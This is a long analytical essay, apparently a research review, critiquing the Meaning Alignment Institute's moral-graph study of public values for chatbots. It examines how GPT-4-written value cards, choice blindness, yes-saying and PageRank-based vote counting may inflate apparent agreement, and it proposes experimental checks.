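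A white supremacist and a volunteer at a neighbourhood food bank could both sincerely approve a card about protecting their community, even though they disagree about who belongs to it, because the card doesn't have to specify that. The Institute acknowledges part of the problem. It writes that its approach reduces conflict by "limiting the vocabulary and scope of debates", and warns that the chatbot could lead people to cards that don't represent their true position.

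People disagree sharply when researchers ask for verdicts on particular cases. In *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data*, Over reports that when participants in the United States rated how immoral various scenarios were, they often gave opposite extreme answers, and 26% of all ratings were at one end of the scale or the other. This is compatible with the work of Klingefjord and colleagues, who never claimed that people agree on verdicts, but it suggests that changing the question from "is this wrong?" to "what should we consider?" could produce much of the agreement by itself.

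I don't think the card format is entirely to blame, though. A card could list "signs that she has not considered the life of the unborn child", which a person can pay attention to and care about for its own sake. A pro-choice participant would probably object to it, and the graph would then contain a real disagreement. In the published interview, the chatbot never asked about the baby. The participant brought up the killing of babies in her first two answers, and both times the chatbot asked for an experience of her own instead. With a different prompt, the chatbot might have followed up on what she said.

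The Institute has released data on what participants contributed, so other researchers could count how many cards from people who opened with a verdict on abortion contain anything the other side would reject. If almost none do, proponents of the hidden-agreement argument still have to explain why the verdicts are missing from the cards. In a reply to *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the study's announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the researchers had collected data on the effects of sensible changes to the process. For this half of the method, the most useful change would be to give half the participants an interviewer that asks about the point in dispute before it asks for a personal story.

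## When a model rewrites what people said

The 95% of moral-graph participants who felt well represented by their card were judging a language model's paraphrase of what they had said. People can approve a paraphrase because it is accurate, but also for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

Suppose a father tells the chatbot that his son has to learn that actions have consequences. The chatbot writes a card that lists "moments when my child can reflect on his choices" and "chances for him to grow from mistakes", and the father agrees that it captures what he meant. He may agree because almost any parent would accept the card, or because it is worded better than anything he would have written. Reading the card may have made him care more about reflection than he did before. Or he may not have noticed that it leaves out consequences.

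His approval means something different in each case. If the card would fit any parent, it is true of him but doesn't show how he differs from other people. If he approved it because he likes the prose, the card may be right or wrong. If it changed his mind, it describes him now, but the interview produced the value it was supposed to record. If he missed the change, the card is wrong, and he would probably agree if someone pointed out the change.

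### Text that fits almost anyone

In the late 1940s the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each of them what was supposedly a sketch of their own character. The sketches were identical and came largely from an astrology book, yet the students rated their accuracy above 4 out of 5 on average. Psychologists call people's tendency to accept vague, mostly flattering descriptions of themselves the Forer effect. Participants in a values study may be prone to it because a card describes its owner at her best, and she reads it just after telling a personal story.

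Yun, Su and Wang (2026) came close to testing this in *AI and My Values*. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a bot named Day for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each, and filled in a standard 57-item values questionnaire. On each participant's behalf, a language model then answered questions such as what the wealthy owe to society. It answered every question four times, once from the participant's chats, once from their questionnaire scores, once from a random set of values, and once from values opposite to their own.

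Participants rated the answers from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me") without knowing which was which. The average ratings were 77 for the answers from chats, 73 for those from the questionnaire, 51 for random values and 35 for opposite values.

So these people did not approve whatever the model wrote. But the answers from random values scored about halfway up the scale, even though the model had used no information about the person. Some participants said they gave these answers middling marks because the answers were "nice", or general enough to cover any kind of value. One participant gave full marks both to an answer from his own chats and to its opposite because, he explained, the two didn't contradict each other.

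The 77 therefore looks better than it is, since only the 26 points above the random version depend on knowing the person. Klingefjord and colleagues have no such baseline, so we can't tell how many of their 95% would have approved a card picked at random from the pool.

### Better written than the original

People can also approve of a moral explanation because a language model wrote it well. As Dolan (2024) reports in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, the psychologist Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues asked GPT-4 and a group of college-educated adults why certain actions were right or wrong, such as a man wearing a ripped T-shirt to his mother's funeral. The researchers then showed 286 other US adults ten pairs of explanations, one in each pair from GPT-4 and the other from a person, without naming the sources. These readers generally rated GPT-4's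 explanations as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent.

When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, readers picked it out about 80% of the time. The most common clues were word choice and length, each cited by 70% of readers. Aharoni thinks they recognised GPT-4's work because it was too good.

GPT-4 also wrote the cards in the moral-graph study. Someone who typed two hurried sentences about her son's homework may approve a card partly because it makes her sound like a more thoughtful parent. That would raise approval for every card but is less likely to decide which card wins a vote, because GPT-4 wrote them all. Style and length matter more in the Habermas Machine study, where the machine's statements competed directly with a human mediator's.

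People can sometimes separate the wording from the view. Some of Yun and colleagues' participants said an answer expressed what they believed but that they would never put it that way. The reverse happened when the model gave one man 5 out of 6 for wanting power over other people. Its explanation sounded just like him, but he had given himself a 2, and he rejected the score because it overstated how much he enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot.

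A researcher could measure the effect of style by giving half the participants their card with the same content in plain, slightly clumsy sentences. If approval is lower in that half, some of the approval in the other half was for the prose.

### Reading that changes the reader's mind

In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with the help of a language model that the researchers had set to favour one side. Both their posts and their answers to a later opinion survey leaned towards that side. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, takes the study as a sign that co-writing tools could have a large and hidden influence on opinions.

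Participants also co-write their values cards with GPT-4, which drafts a text that they then adjust. Klingefjord and colleagues did not set GPT-4 to favour either side on abortion, so any push towards one side would come from what it tends to write by default.

Yun and colleagues recorded a small case of such a push. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading the model's explanation he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The researchers call this automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output.

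A woman in the same study had given herself 5 for caring about nature, and the model gave her 2. She decided the lower score was fair, because she cared but wasn't doing much about it. She seems more likely to have gained understanding, since she could name the distinction she had overlooked. The man may have learned something about himself too, or he may have given up a view he held because the explanation was fluent.

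An altered answer can also replace the original in memory. In an experiment in *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), researchers secretly changed some of people's questionnaire answers and later asked them what they had answered. When people had not noticed a change, 68% of the answers they reported had moved towards the altered version, while they misreported 19% of their unaltered answers. Participants surveyed at the end of a values interview may therefore be comparing the card with a memory that the card has already shaped. Researchers can avoid this by asking participants to write down what matters to them before they see any card, and then showing them those words next to the card.

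If GPT-4 nudges hundreds of people in the same direction, their cards will resemble one another more than their views did. Two studies make this plausible, though neither tested values cards. Yun and colleagues found that their model tended to overestimate how much participants valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave 90 short scenarios of wrongdoing to six language models from the United States, France and China, including GPT-4. On average the models rated unfairness the most serious wrong and disloyalty the least serious, and their moral profiles were mostly alike.

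From these results, we would expect cards that play down loyalty and tradition, but the "Religious Adherence" card added feelings of loyalty. Because the models are similar, researchers who check for a push by repeating the interviews with another company's model may get the same cards even if those cards are inaccurate.

### Changes that people miss

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to fill in a survey on a clipboard. About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. They rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

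The researchers had covered part of the first page with a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions of the statements. A woman who had strongly agreed that email surveillance ought to be forbidden would turn back and find her mark beside a statement that it ought to be permitted.

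The researchers then asked each person to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and to explain them. Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, either at once or when the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had seemed wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals than the rest.

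The researchers call this choice blindness, and later studies have found it repeatedly. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers during a Swedish election campaign to place them in the opposite political camp. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues used a similar trick on 56 people in Buenos Aires and adapted it for a website, where 3,106 people finished the survey. In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues altered the ratings that people in New York gave Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump before the 2016 presidential election, moving them towards the middle instead of reversing them.

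Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to text written by a language model. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and chose the better one, as workers do when producing data for reinforcement learning from human feedback. On four of the twenty pairs, they next saw the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected, and were asked why they had chosen it.

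| Study | What the researchers secretly changed | Share of changes people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral answers, to their opposite | 47% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Political answers, to the other camp | 22% at most |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in the street | Political answers, to their opposite | 40% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Political answers, to just past the midpoint | 45% |
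| Strandberg and colleagues, in New York | Ratings of two candidates, towards the middle | 12% |
| Wu | Which of two chatbot responses the person had chosen | 9% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers counted catches differently. Wu's figure is the weakest. It comes from a single-author preprint, for which Wu used language models to code whether each participant had noticed and counted only those who explicitly wrote that the response wasn't the one they had chosen.

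Some people who don't object may still sense that something is wrong. In Rieznik and colleagues' online experiment, participants reported less confidence in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they let the altered ones stand. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, but those who described them in the final questionnaire had still let most of the swaps they were shown pass. Whether participants missed the error or kept quiet about it makes little difference to a researcher who counts approvals.

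*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants spoke up about more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. A fluent chatbot that says it is helping to improve ChatGPT probably seems very reliable. Researchers could counter that by telling participants that the drafts often contain mistakes and that finding them is part of the job.

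### Why softening matters more than reversal

A values card is a much fairer test of people's attention than secretly altering their answers on a clipboard, because participants in the moral-graph study could correct their cards, while most choice-blindness researchers did not invite corrections. But the online version of the Argentine study asked people after each answer whether they wanted to change it, and they still let 55% of the altered answers stand.

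GPT-4 is also more likely to leave out the strongest part of a participant's view than to reverse it, and the New York experiment suggests that people readily accept this kind of change. Strandberg and colleagues altered 69 people's answers, raising the average number of neutral ratings from about four to about eight out of twelve. The researchers then told participants that most of their answers were "open-minded" and asked why. Of the participants, 94% justified the moderate position, often by saying, for example, that they wanted to see both sides. When the researchers repeated the experiment online with 498 people, Clinton and Trump supporters accepted the changes at nearly the same rate.

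At the end of the New York sessions, participants rated how competent each candidate would be as a leader. Although they had explained why they were moderates, the gap between their two ratings was as wide as in a comparison group whose answers nobody had altered. Rieznik and colleagues similarly found that almost nobody changed their voting intention. In the Swedish election experiment, however, some people's voting intentions did move towards the altered answers.

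Cards could create agreement in the same way. If GPT-4 softens the views of people on both sides of a question, their cards will look alike and each person will sincerely approve their own, but they will disagree again as soon as somebody asks for a verdict. Something close to this happened in the abortion interview, where the participant insisted on her condition about Christians but accepted a card that left out the killing of babies, perhaps because she thought the point too obvious to repeat.

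### What a conversation can catch

Questionnaires aren't a perfect record of people's values either. Yun and colleagues drew two charts of each participant's values, one from the questionnaire and one from a model's reading of the chats, and asked which represented the participant better, without saying which was which. Fifteen of the twenty participants (75%) chose the questionnaire's chart. With so few people, the true share who prefer it could be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten.

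Some participants who read the model's explanations found mistakes in their own answers. One woman said she had misread questions about leadership, which the model had interpreted correctly. Another, who is Korean, thought that people from her country tend to pick the middle of a scale, and that she would be more opinionated if she answered again. A third found the model most accurate on the questions where he had wanted to reply "it depends", an answer he could give in a conversation but not on a scale from 1 to 6.

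The chats had gaps as well. The model treated a subject that never came up as one the person didn't care about, and it took one man's mention of a cheap kebab as evidence of how much he valued wealth. An interviewer who asks about the matter at hand avoids many of these errors, so the moral-graph method has an advantage over reading casual chats. That is a good reason to keep the interview, but a polished card could still be inaccurate, so the write-up should be checked separately.

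### Three cards without labels

Researchers can run that check by showing each participant three cards in random order, without saying where they came from. One is the participant's own card, one comes from a different participant's interview about the same question, and one is a generic card that nearly anyone could accept, such as one about noticing when someone needs support. The same model should write all three, at the same length and in the same style, so that the quality of the writing can't favour any of them. Participants first rate how well each card captures what they care about, and then pick the one they think came from their interview.

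| Ratings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Own card well above the other two | The card captures something particular to the person |
| Own and other person's cards equal, generic card lower | People share these values, or the interview led them to the same ones |
| All three high and equal | People are approving general wording, good prose or the researcher's effort |

If 100 people guess at random, about 33 will pick their own card, and the chance that 43 or more will is less than one in thirty. But people may recognise their card from details. Several of Yun and colleagues' participants could tell which answers came from their chats because of a remark about national parks or their own turns of phrase. Researchers should remove such details first, and rely on the ratings more than on the guesses.

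The middle row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because it could result from real common ground or from an interview that flattened people's differences. To tell these apart, it helps to choose the other person's card from someone who opened with the opposite verdict, and then ask participants what their own card leaves out. If people on both sides answer with their verdict on abortion, the interview has removed the dispute. If they have nothing to add, the case for shared values is stronger.

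Klingefjord and colleagues already have part of the data for a rough version of this test, because participants whose cards matched one in the pool rated a stranger's card instead of their own. If the released data identify these participants, researchers could compare their ratings with those of people who saw their own card. Equal ratings would be only weak evidence that the matching worked, because the ratings could also be equal if the cards in the pool suited almost everybody.

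The three cards can't show whether people notice a missing point. To test that, researchers could remove one condition that a participant had stated twice and count how many people ask for it back. Afterwards, they should tell everyone about the omission and restore the full card, because otherwise some participants may remember the altered version as what they said.

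## Asking which value is wiser: stories, votes and the moral graph

After the interview, each participant in the moral-graph study judged three short stories about a person who moves from one value to another. The votes on these stories decided which value cards ranked highest. The finding that Americans agree about which values are wiser therefore depends on how the researchers chose the pairs of cards, wrote the stories and counted the votes.

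### How GPT-4 chose the pairs

The 85 cards could form 3,570 pairs, too many to vote on, so GPT-4 made the first selection. Klingefjord and colleagues prompted it to group cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of one another. For a pair from the same group, GPT-4 then answered questions as someone who had moved from the first card to the second. The questions covered what both values were really about, what was now clearer about the first one, and how each item on the old list had changed.

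For the move from discipline to curiosity, GPT-4 wrote that the person had wanted discipline in order to foster achievement and personal growth. It then converted the old items one by one, so role models of discipline became curious people who achieve great things in their field. Participants saw only the two cards, a context ("When motivation is an issue") and the finished story about the astronomy enthusiast, and then said whether he had become wiser.

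Stories have an advantage over a vote on the cards alone because readers see a reason for the change and can reject it. But GPT-4 writes the reason, and it may misstate why a parent originally wanted discipline.

The grouping also limits which disagreements can appear. GPT-4 could easily group two cards about how to support a frightened person. But it would probably never pair a card about protecting unborn life with one about a woman's control over her own body, because they are not versions of each other, so nobody would vote on them. Any figure for how often participants disagreed covers only the pairs that GPT-4 had already judged compatible.

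The software then gave each participant the three stories closest to their own card. People therefore voted on subjects they cared about, which probably made their answers more thoughtful. But religious participants probably cast many of the votes on religious cards, so the voters on any one pair may not have been representative.

### Which way the story runs

Every story has a direction. In the published example, the astronomy enthusiast ends up better off and doesn't miss anything about his old routines.

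Neither published account of the study describes showing some participants the same pair in reverse. GPT-4 was told to look for wiser and less wise versions of a value, which suggests it chose the direction before anyone voted. The Meaning Alignment Institute does mention dropping two "bidirectional edges" because voters disagreed about which value was wiser. That could mean some pairs ran in both directions, or only that some voters thought a character had become less wise. The Institute has published its code and data, so repeating the analysis should settle the question.

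Other experiments give reason to worry about one-sided stories. For *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), three researchers gave people advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice influenced people whether or not it came with an argument. Readers of a transition story may likewise follow the narrator's verdict without weighing his reasons. The influence may also last, according to Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, although they studied conversations, not stories.

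Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest replacing GPT-4's stories with real ones from participants' chats. Real stories would also show which way people actually changed their minds. The woman in the abortion interview went from being pro-choice to opposing abortion, and a collection of such stories would show how many people had moved in each direction.

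### When votes become an edge

The two accounts of the study give different rules for turning votes into an edge.

| | Meaning Alignment Institute, October 2023 | Klingefjord and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Wiser, less wise, unrelated or parallel, unsure | Yes, no, not sure |
| What an edge needs | No substantial minority who think it goes the other way, and little spread among the answers | A majority who agree that one value is wiser |
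| Left out as contested | 2 of 71 pairs with enough votes | About 4% |

The Meaning Alignment Institute measures the spread of answers with entropy, which is zero when everybody gives the same answer and highest (2 bits, with four possible answers) when voters divide evenly among them. Suppose 20 people read a story, and 11 say the character became wiser, seven say less wise and two are unsure. This is an edge under the majority rule but not under the 2023 rule, because seven opponents are a substantial minority.

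Now suppose 11 say wiser, nobody says less wise, five say the two values are unrelated and four are unsure. The majority rule again gives an edge. Although no one opposes it this time, the entropy is slightly higher than before, 1.44 bits against 1.34, so the 2023 rule might still exclude the pair. The Institute specifies the exact cut-offs in its code.

The 2023 rule tests agreement better. Offering four answers is also better than offering three, because it separates people who think the change was a mistake from people who think the two values are simply different.

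Neither account gives the number of votes behind each edge, but there can't have been many. If 500 people each judged three stories, they cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 per edge if all of them went to the 100 edges in the final graph. If the wider public were evenly split on a story and nobody was unsure, a sample of 15 would still produce a majority for yes half the time. Even 12 yes votes out of 15 are compatible with public support anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

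### How PageRank picks a winner

Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank to find the winning cards for each context. PageRank models someone who starts on a random card and keeps moving. Most of the time, conventionally 85%, they follow an arrow to a wiser card. Otherwise, or if no arrow leads away from the card, they jump to any card at random. A card's score is the share of time they spend on it.

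In an invented example, four cards about a boy's homework are titled Obedience, Rewards, Routine and Finding Out Why. The last is about asking him what puts him off. Of 18 people who read a story about moving from Obedience to Routine, 14 say Routine is wiser. Of 17 who read about moving from Rewards to Routine, 13 say Routine is wiser. Of 18 who read about moving from Routine to Finding Out Why, a smaller majority of 10 say Finding Out Why is wiser.

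| Card | Arrows pointing to it | Yes votes for it | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Rewards | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Routine | 2 | 27 | 33.8% |
| Finding Out Why | 1 | 10 | 41.2% |

Routine has far more votes, but Finding Out Why wins because it inherits most of Routine's support. Suppose six of the eight people who didn't say yes to the last story thought the character had become less wise. The 2023 rule would then remove that arrow. Routine would win with 47.4%, and Finding Out Why would fall to 17.5%, level with the other two cards. In this example, what the chatbot tells parents depends on the edge rule.

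Klingefjord and colleagues defend inherited support by comparing it to hiring. To find the best person for an unusual job, you can ask people to vote for a candidate, or ask everyone for the best person they know and follow the chain of referrals. The referrals may well lead to someone better.

In its August 2023 plan, the Meaning Alignment Institute made a similar argument. Suppose Alice thinks that Betty's value is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this subject, so her vote can count for Carla's value as well. That made sense in the plan, which had participants compare other people's values with the one they had written. In the actual study, whichever participants receive the story about moving from Betty's card to Carla's judge that move. Betty may not be among them, and Alice has endorsed only Betty's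 value, not these other participants' judgement.

A chain of improvements can also lead back to where it started. Someone who keeps quiet about a friend's mistakes may become wiser by learning to be blunt, and a blunt person may become wiser by learning tact. But if tact mostly means not mentioning the mistakes, the friend is no better off. Klingefjord and colleagues say they assume that support carries along the chain, and that their data seem to back this up for one step.

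### What 500 Americans produced

The final graph contained one small cycle, a loop in which participants judged each value wiser than the one before. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that participants "overwhelmingly converge" on the direction of the changes and that people can judge moral reasoning they haven't lived through.

Some of the edges are good advice for a chatbot. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, participants thought it wiser to help a confused person engage with her confusion than to help her follow her intuition. They thought finding her a human mentor, or helping her explore her options, was better than giving her a bulleted list of viewpoints, and helping her think critically about the viewpoints was better still. People on both sides of the abortion debate can accept all of this, because it concerns how to talk to the girl, not what she should do.

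In October 2023 the Institute said that 71 potential edges had enough votes to consider and that it dropped two, which leaves 69. The paper, published five months later, reports 100 edges from what appears to be the same trial. Neither account explains the difference. The share of contested pairs also differs, from just under 3% (two of 71) in the Institute's account to about 4% in the paper.

The majority rule may have let in pairs that the Institute had set aside for lack of votes. If so, nearly a third of the published graph's edges are based on even fewer votes than the others. The researchers may also have collected more votes or grouped the contexts differently. Anyone who wants to rely on the graph should first recount the edges from the released data under both rules.

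Finding only one cycle is weak evidence of coherence, because a graph with 100 arrows among 85 cards would have few cycles even if the arrows were placed at random. In its August 2023 plan, the Meaning Alignment Institute expected cycles to reveal conflicts of interest, because each group would claim that its own value was the more comprehensive one. Random arrows would produce only one or two cycles of three to five cards on average, or about four if every arrow stayed within one of the three questions. One cycle is fewer than chance would suggest, but not by much. A graph with several hundred arrows would be a harder test.

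### A third value for Republicans and Democrats

The claim that Republicans and Democrats often agree on a third value comes from a search of the Meaning Alignment Institute's data. The Institute looked for cases where a Republican had voted for value A and a Democrat for value B, and each had then judged another value, C, wiser than their own choice.

This would be an impressive kind of agreement, because both people prefer C to the value they first chose. The Institute also deserves credit for not building this result into its counting. It used no bridging rule and chose edges without considering participants' political party.

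But the Republican and the Democrat answered different questions. The Republican read about someone moving from A to C, and the Democrat about someone moving from B to C. Both think C is an improvement, but they may disagree about how large it is, and we don't know what either thinks of the other's starting point.

One voter from each party is also enough to make a case. Several arrows often lead to the same card, so such cases will turn up whenever readers say yes to most stories, even if only out of habit or politeness. The paper and the report don't give the overall share of yes votes, which is needed to judge how surprising the cases are.

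Comparing the parties edge by edge would be more direct, but with about 15 votes per edge, each party would have cast only six or seven. A researcher could instead choose ten pairs and collect 100 votes from each party on every pair. At three stories per person, that would take about 670 people, not many more than took part in the original study.

### The rise of Informed Autonomy

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped the values in the graph would become wiser as more people took part. To test this, they treated relevant life experience as a kind of expertise. Of the 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, 22%, or about 13, produced the same card, "Informed Autonomy".

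Klingefjord and colleagues then tracked the card's position as the votes accumulated. It rose to the top when ranked by PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by the number of direct votes. They take this as some evidence that their method brings out expert values that ordinary voting would miss.

That may be so, but the two counts used answers from the same participants and moved in opposite directions. You can conclude that the card rose because it was wise only if you already believe that PageRank measures wisdom better than votes do. The trend also concerns one card on one question, and the researchers chose that card because it was common among these women, not because they had a separate reason to think it wise.

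The woman who wanted the girl to follow the Bible probably counts as an expert by the same definition, since she said she would have had an abortion in college, but her card lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth". So other participants' votes decided which experienced women's values won, and most of those voters had probably never faced the choice.

### Cards that suited every question

When participants chose wise cards without reading a story, cards from every question were chosen about equally often, around 38% of the time. The way the software selected cards to show may explain this. Klingefjord and colleagues report that it took the 12 cards with the highest approval so far and the 12 newest, sorted them by similarity to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. Participants picked two or three of the six on average, which counts against the idea that they approved of everything.

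The tie is at odds with another part of the paper, though. Klingefjord and colleagues argue against averaging people's values because values are "highly contextual", and what matters in one situation may not matter in another. If that is right, cards about abortion should do at least somewhat better on the abortion question than cards about homework or the Capitol riot. The tie suggests that the cards were fairly general, which helps with new situations but gives a chatbot less guidance in any particular one.

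To test whether the cards are general or merely sound wise, a researcher could add one that plainly doesn't fit, such as a card about historical precision for the pregnant girl. If participants also choose it 38% of the time, they are responding to how wise a card sounds. If they reject it but accept other cards from the weapons question, there is much better evidence that the cards are general.

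### What the 89% agreed to

The paper describes the 89% both as people who found their card's position fair and as people who endorsed the winning card over their own. Both descriptions appear to come from one question. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own card beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one they had voted less wise, and asked whether the participant's card had ended up in a fair position. The appendix that gives the second, stronger description refers back to this question.

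A participant could call her card's place fair because it lost the vote, or because it ranks above a card she likes less. Only people who prefer the winning card to their own have judged another value wiser than one they hold.

Two other claims in the paper depend on the stronger reading. One is PageRank's assumption that support carries along a chain of cards. The other is the hope that people could check moral improvements proposed by a far more capable AI, since participants had already endorsed values that others thought wiser than theirs. If the 89% only thought the process was fair, this question gives neither claim much support.

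The Meaning Alignment Institute set itself a stricter standard for the second claim. Under that standard, an AI must not be able to produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary changes of value. GPT-4's stories have not been shown to meet it, because nobody has reported whether readers would reject a story about a change of value in the wrong direction.

To fix this in a future study, researchers should ask participants separately whether the card's position is fair and whether they would now prefer the other card, and report the second answer only for people whose card lost.

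### Satisfaction and the two Polis votes

Most participants enjoyed the study, and one wrote, "I wish I could do more." In the survey afterwards, 70.3% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. Participants from both parties said they would trust the process to create a wise version of ChatGPT and expected their own contributions to count.

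Klingefjord and colleagues compared these ratings with those from their two Polis votes, each with 300 Americans, one on rules for a chatbot and one on the abortion question. The moral-graph process scored higher on every question they compared, including whether people trusted the process and whether they felt their submissions expressed what they cared about.

This is useful for anyone deciding how to consult the public, because people are more likely to accept rules from a process they trust. But it doesn't show whether participants' values converged. A participant in the moral-graph study spends 15 minutes with a chatbot that asks about her life and writes a thoughtful description of her, while a Polis voter clicks through strangers' comments. She could enjoy the chatbot more even if the 500 participants did not agree on any values.

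The second Polis vote was also at a disadvantage because Klingefjord and colleagues seeded it with the first 25 opening answers from their own study, which participants had typed before GPT-4 helped them. Moral-graph participants read finished cards instead. Starting a third Polis vote with 25 finished cards would show how much of the difference comes from the writing.

The Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike. No participant had used a chatbot trained on the graph, so they all rated the process without having experienced its results.

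### What happened to the larger graph

After the trial, the Institute planned a graph with 100 questions instead of three and participants from all over the world. It said it needed $50,000 to recruit them and run the models, which looks tight. The first study had about 167 people per question, so keeping that number for 100 questions would take nearly 17,000 people, and the budget would cover about $3 for each.

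In their paper, Klingefjord and colleagues said they were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. The paper's only evidence that the graph could guide a chatbot was a single conversation. One of them played a parent whose child refuses to take Ritalin and talked to a version of GPT-4 that looked up suitable cards at each turn.

The larger graph seems to have changed during the project. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* page lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress. "Synthetic" normally means that a model generates the data, in which case the graph would contain no public votes. In his final report on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects, Klingefjord says only that the money came from other sources and refers readers to the Institute's newsletter.

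The model that did appear was the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on synthetic conversations. A chain of prompts worked out what to pay attention to in each situation, wrote an answer accordingly, and marked which parts of the answer came from which consideration. The institute doesn't mention a moral graph or any public vote in its description of the model, and says there is no accompanying paper. WiseLLama tests whether values written as lists of things to notice can shape a chatbot's answers, but it can't show whether the public's votes on wisdom improve them.

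The researchers have since moved on to broader questions. From 2024 to February 2026, the Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter covered the integrity of AI models, an economic system for a world with very capable AI, and the new constitution for Claude, but no post title announced a larger or global moral graph. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends two of the Institute's founding ideas, richer descriptions of values and AI that serves those values, to institutions. Tessler and Bakker, who led the Habermas Machine study, are among its many co-authors.

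No independent team appears to have repeated the original study. A replication on one question would need only a few hundred people. Researchers could set the rule for drawing edges in advance, publish the votes for every pair of values, and show half the readers each story in reverse.

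## Yes-saying and guessing what the researcher wants

An arrow in the moral graph depends on most readers answering yes when asked whether the person in a story became wiser. Some answer yes because they have weighed the two values, but others may do so out of habits that survey researchers have studied for decades. The same habits affect people who click "agree" on a rule for a chatbot or endorse a group statement.

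### Four reasons to say yes

Acquiescence, or yes-saying, is the tendency to answer yes or agree whatever the content of the question. Jon Krosnick, a psychologist who studies survey methods, defines it in nearly these words. A demand effect is a change in participants' answers caused by their guesses about what the researcher hopes to find.

Suppose four people say yes to the story about the astronomy enthusiast. Ana thinks curiosity does serve the purpose discipline was meant to serve. Ben finds the question confusing and says yes because it is easier. Carla notices that the story ends happily and assumes the researchers want her to approve. Dev worries that saying no would make him look like a strict, joyless parent.

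Only Ana has made a wiser-value judgment. To tell the others apart, a researcher would have to change something about the study. If she asked whether the enthusiast had lost sight of something important, Ben would say yes again and contradict himself. Carla would change her answer if she came to believe that the researchers were hoping for a no. Dev wants to give a respectable answer, a motive called social desirability. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) distinguishes this from demand effects, because the respectable answer may not be the one the researcher wants.

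People may say yes out of habit because they are agreeable by temperament, because they defer to a researcher they see as more important, or because they don't know how to answer. Not knowing how to answer is a particular concern for the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues describe judging which value is wiser as difficult for participants, and they added the stories to make it manageable.

### How much yes-saying inflates agreement

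Researchers can measure acquiescence by asking half their respondents about a claim and the other half about its opposite. Hill and Roberts did this with 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China (*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, 2023, corrected 2025). For example, some people judged the statement "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others judged the statement that he did not. If nobody said yes out of habit, both versions would give the same estimate of how many people believe the claim.

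On all but one question, more people appeared to believe the claim when agreeing meant endorsing it. Some gaps were tiny, but others were large. When respondents judged whether the FBI director had told Congress about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server, 64% appeared to believe it under one wording and 22% under the other. Paying people for correct answers did not solve the problem.

Hill and Roberts also included a few statements about what ought to happen, which are closer to the rules people propose for chatbots. In their US sample, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election even if they narrowly lose, but only 52% disagreed with the statement that candidates "need not" accept it. These two statements may not be exact opposites, but the pattern was the same when the researchers repeated the analysis with 35 questions where they had done little more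 than add or remove the word "not".

The 2025 correction concerned education, which the survey company had coded as −3105 for 14 respondents. Those values distorted the result. Without them, better-educated people seemed to say yes more often, which contradicted decades of earlier research.

The cause turned out to be the panel. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* repeated the experiment in August 2025 on Lucid, the online platform that supplied the original US sample, and on a better panel run by the company Bovitz. The average gap between the two wordings was about 15 points in the original survey, 12 points in the repeat on Lucid and 5 points on the Bovitz panel. The link with education also disappeared on the Bovitz panel. The paper attributes the Lucid results to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom probably claimed degrees they didn't have. Excluding people who failed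 attention checks only partly fixed the problem.

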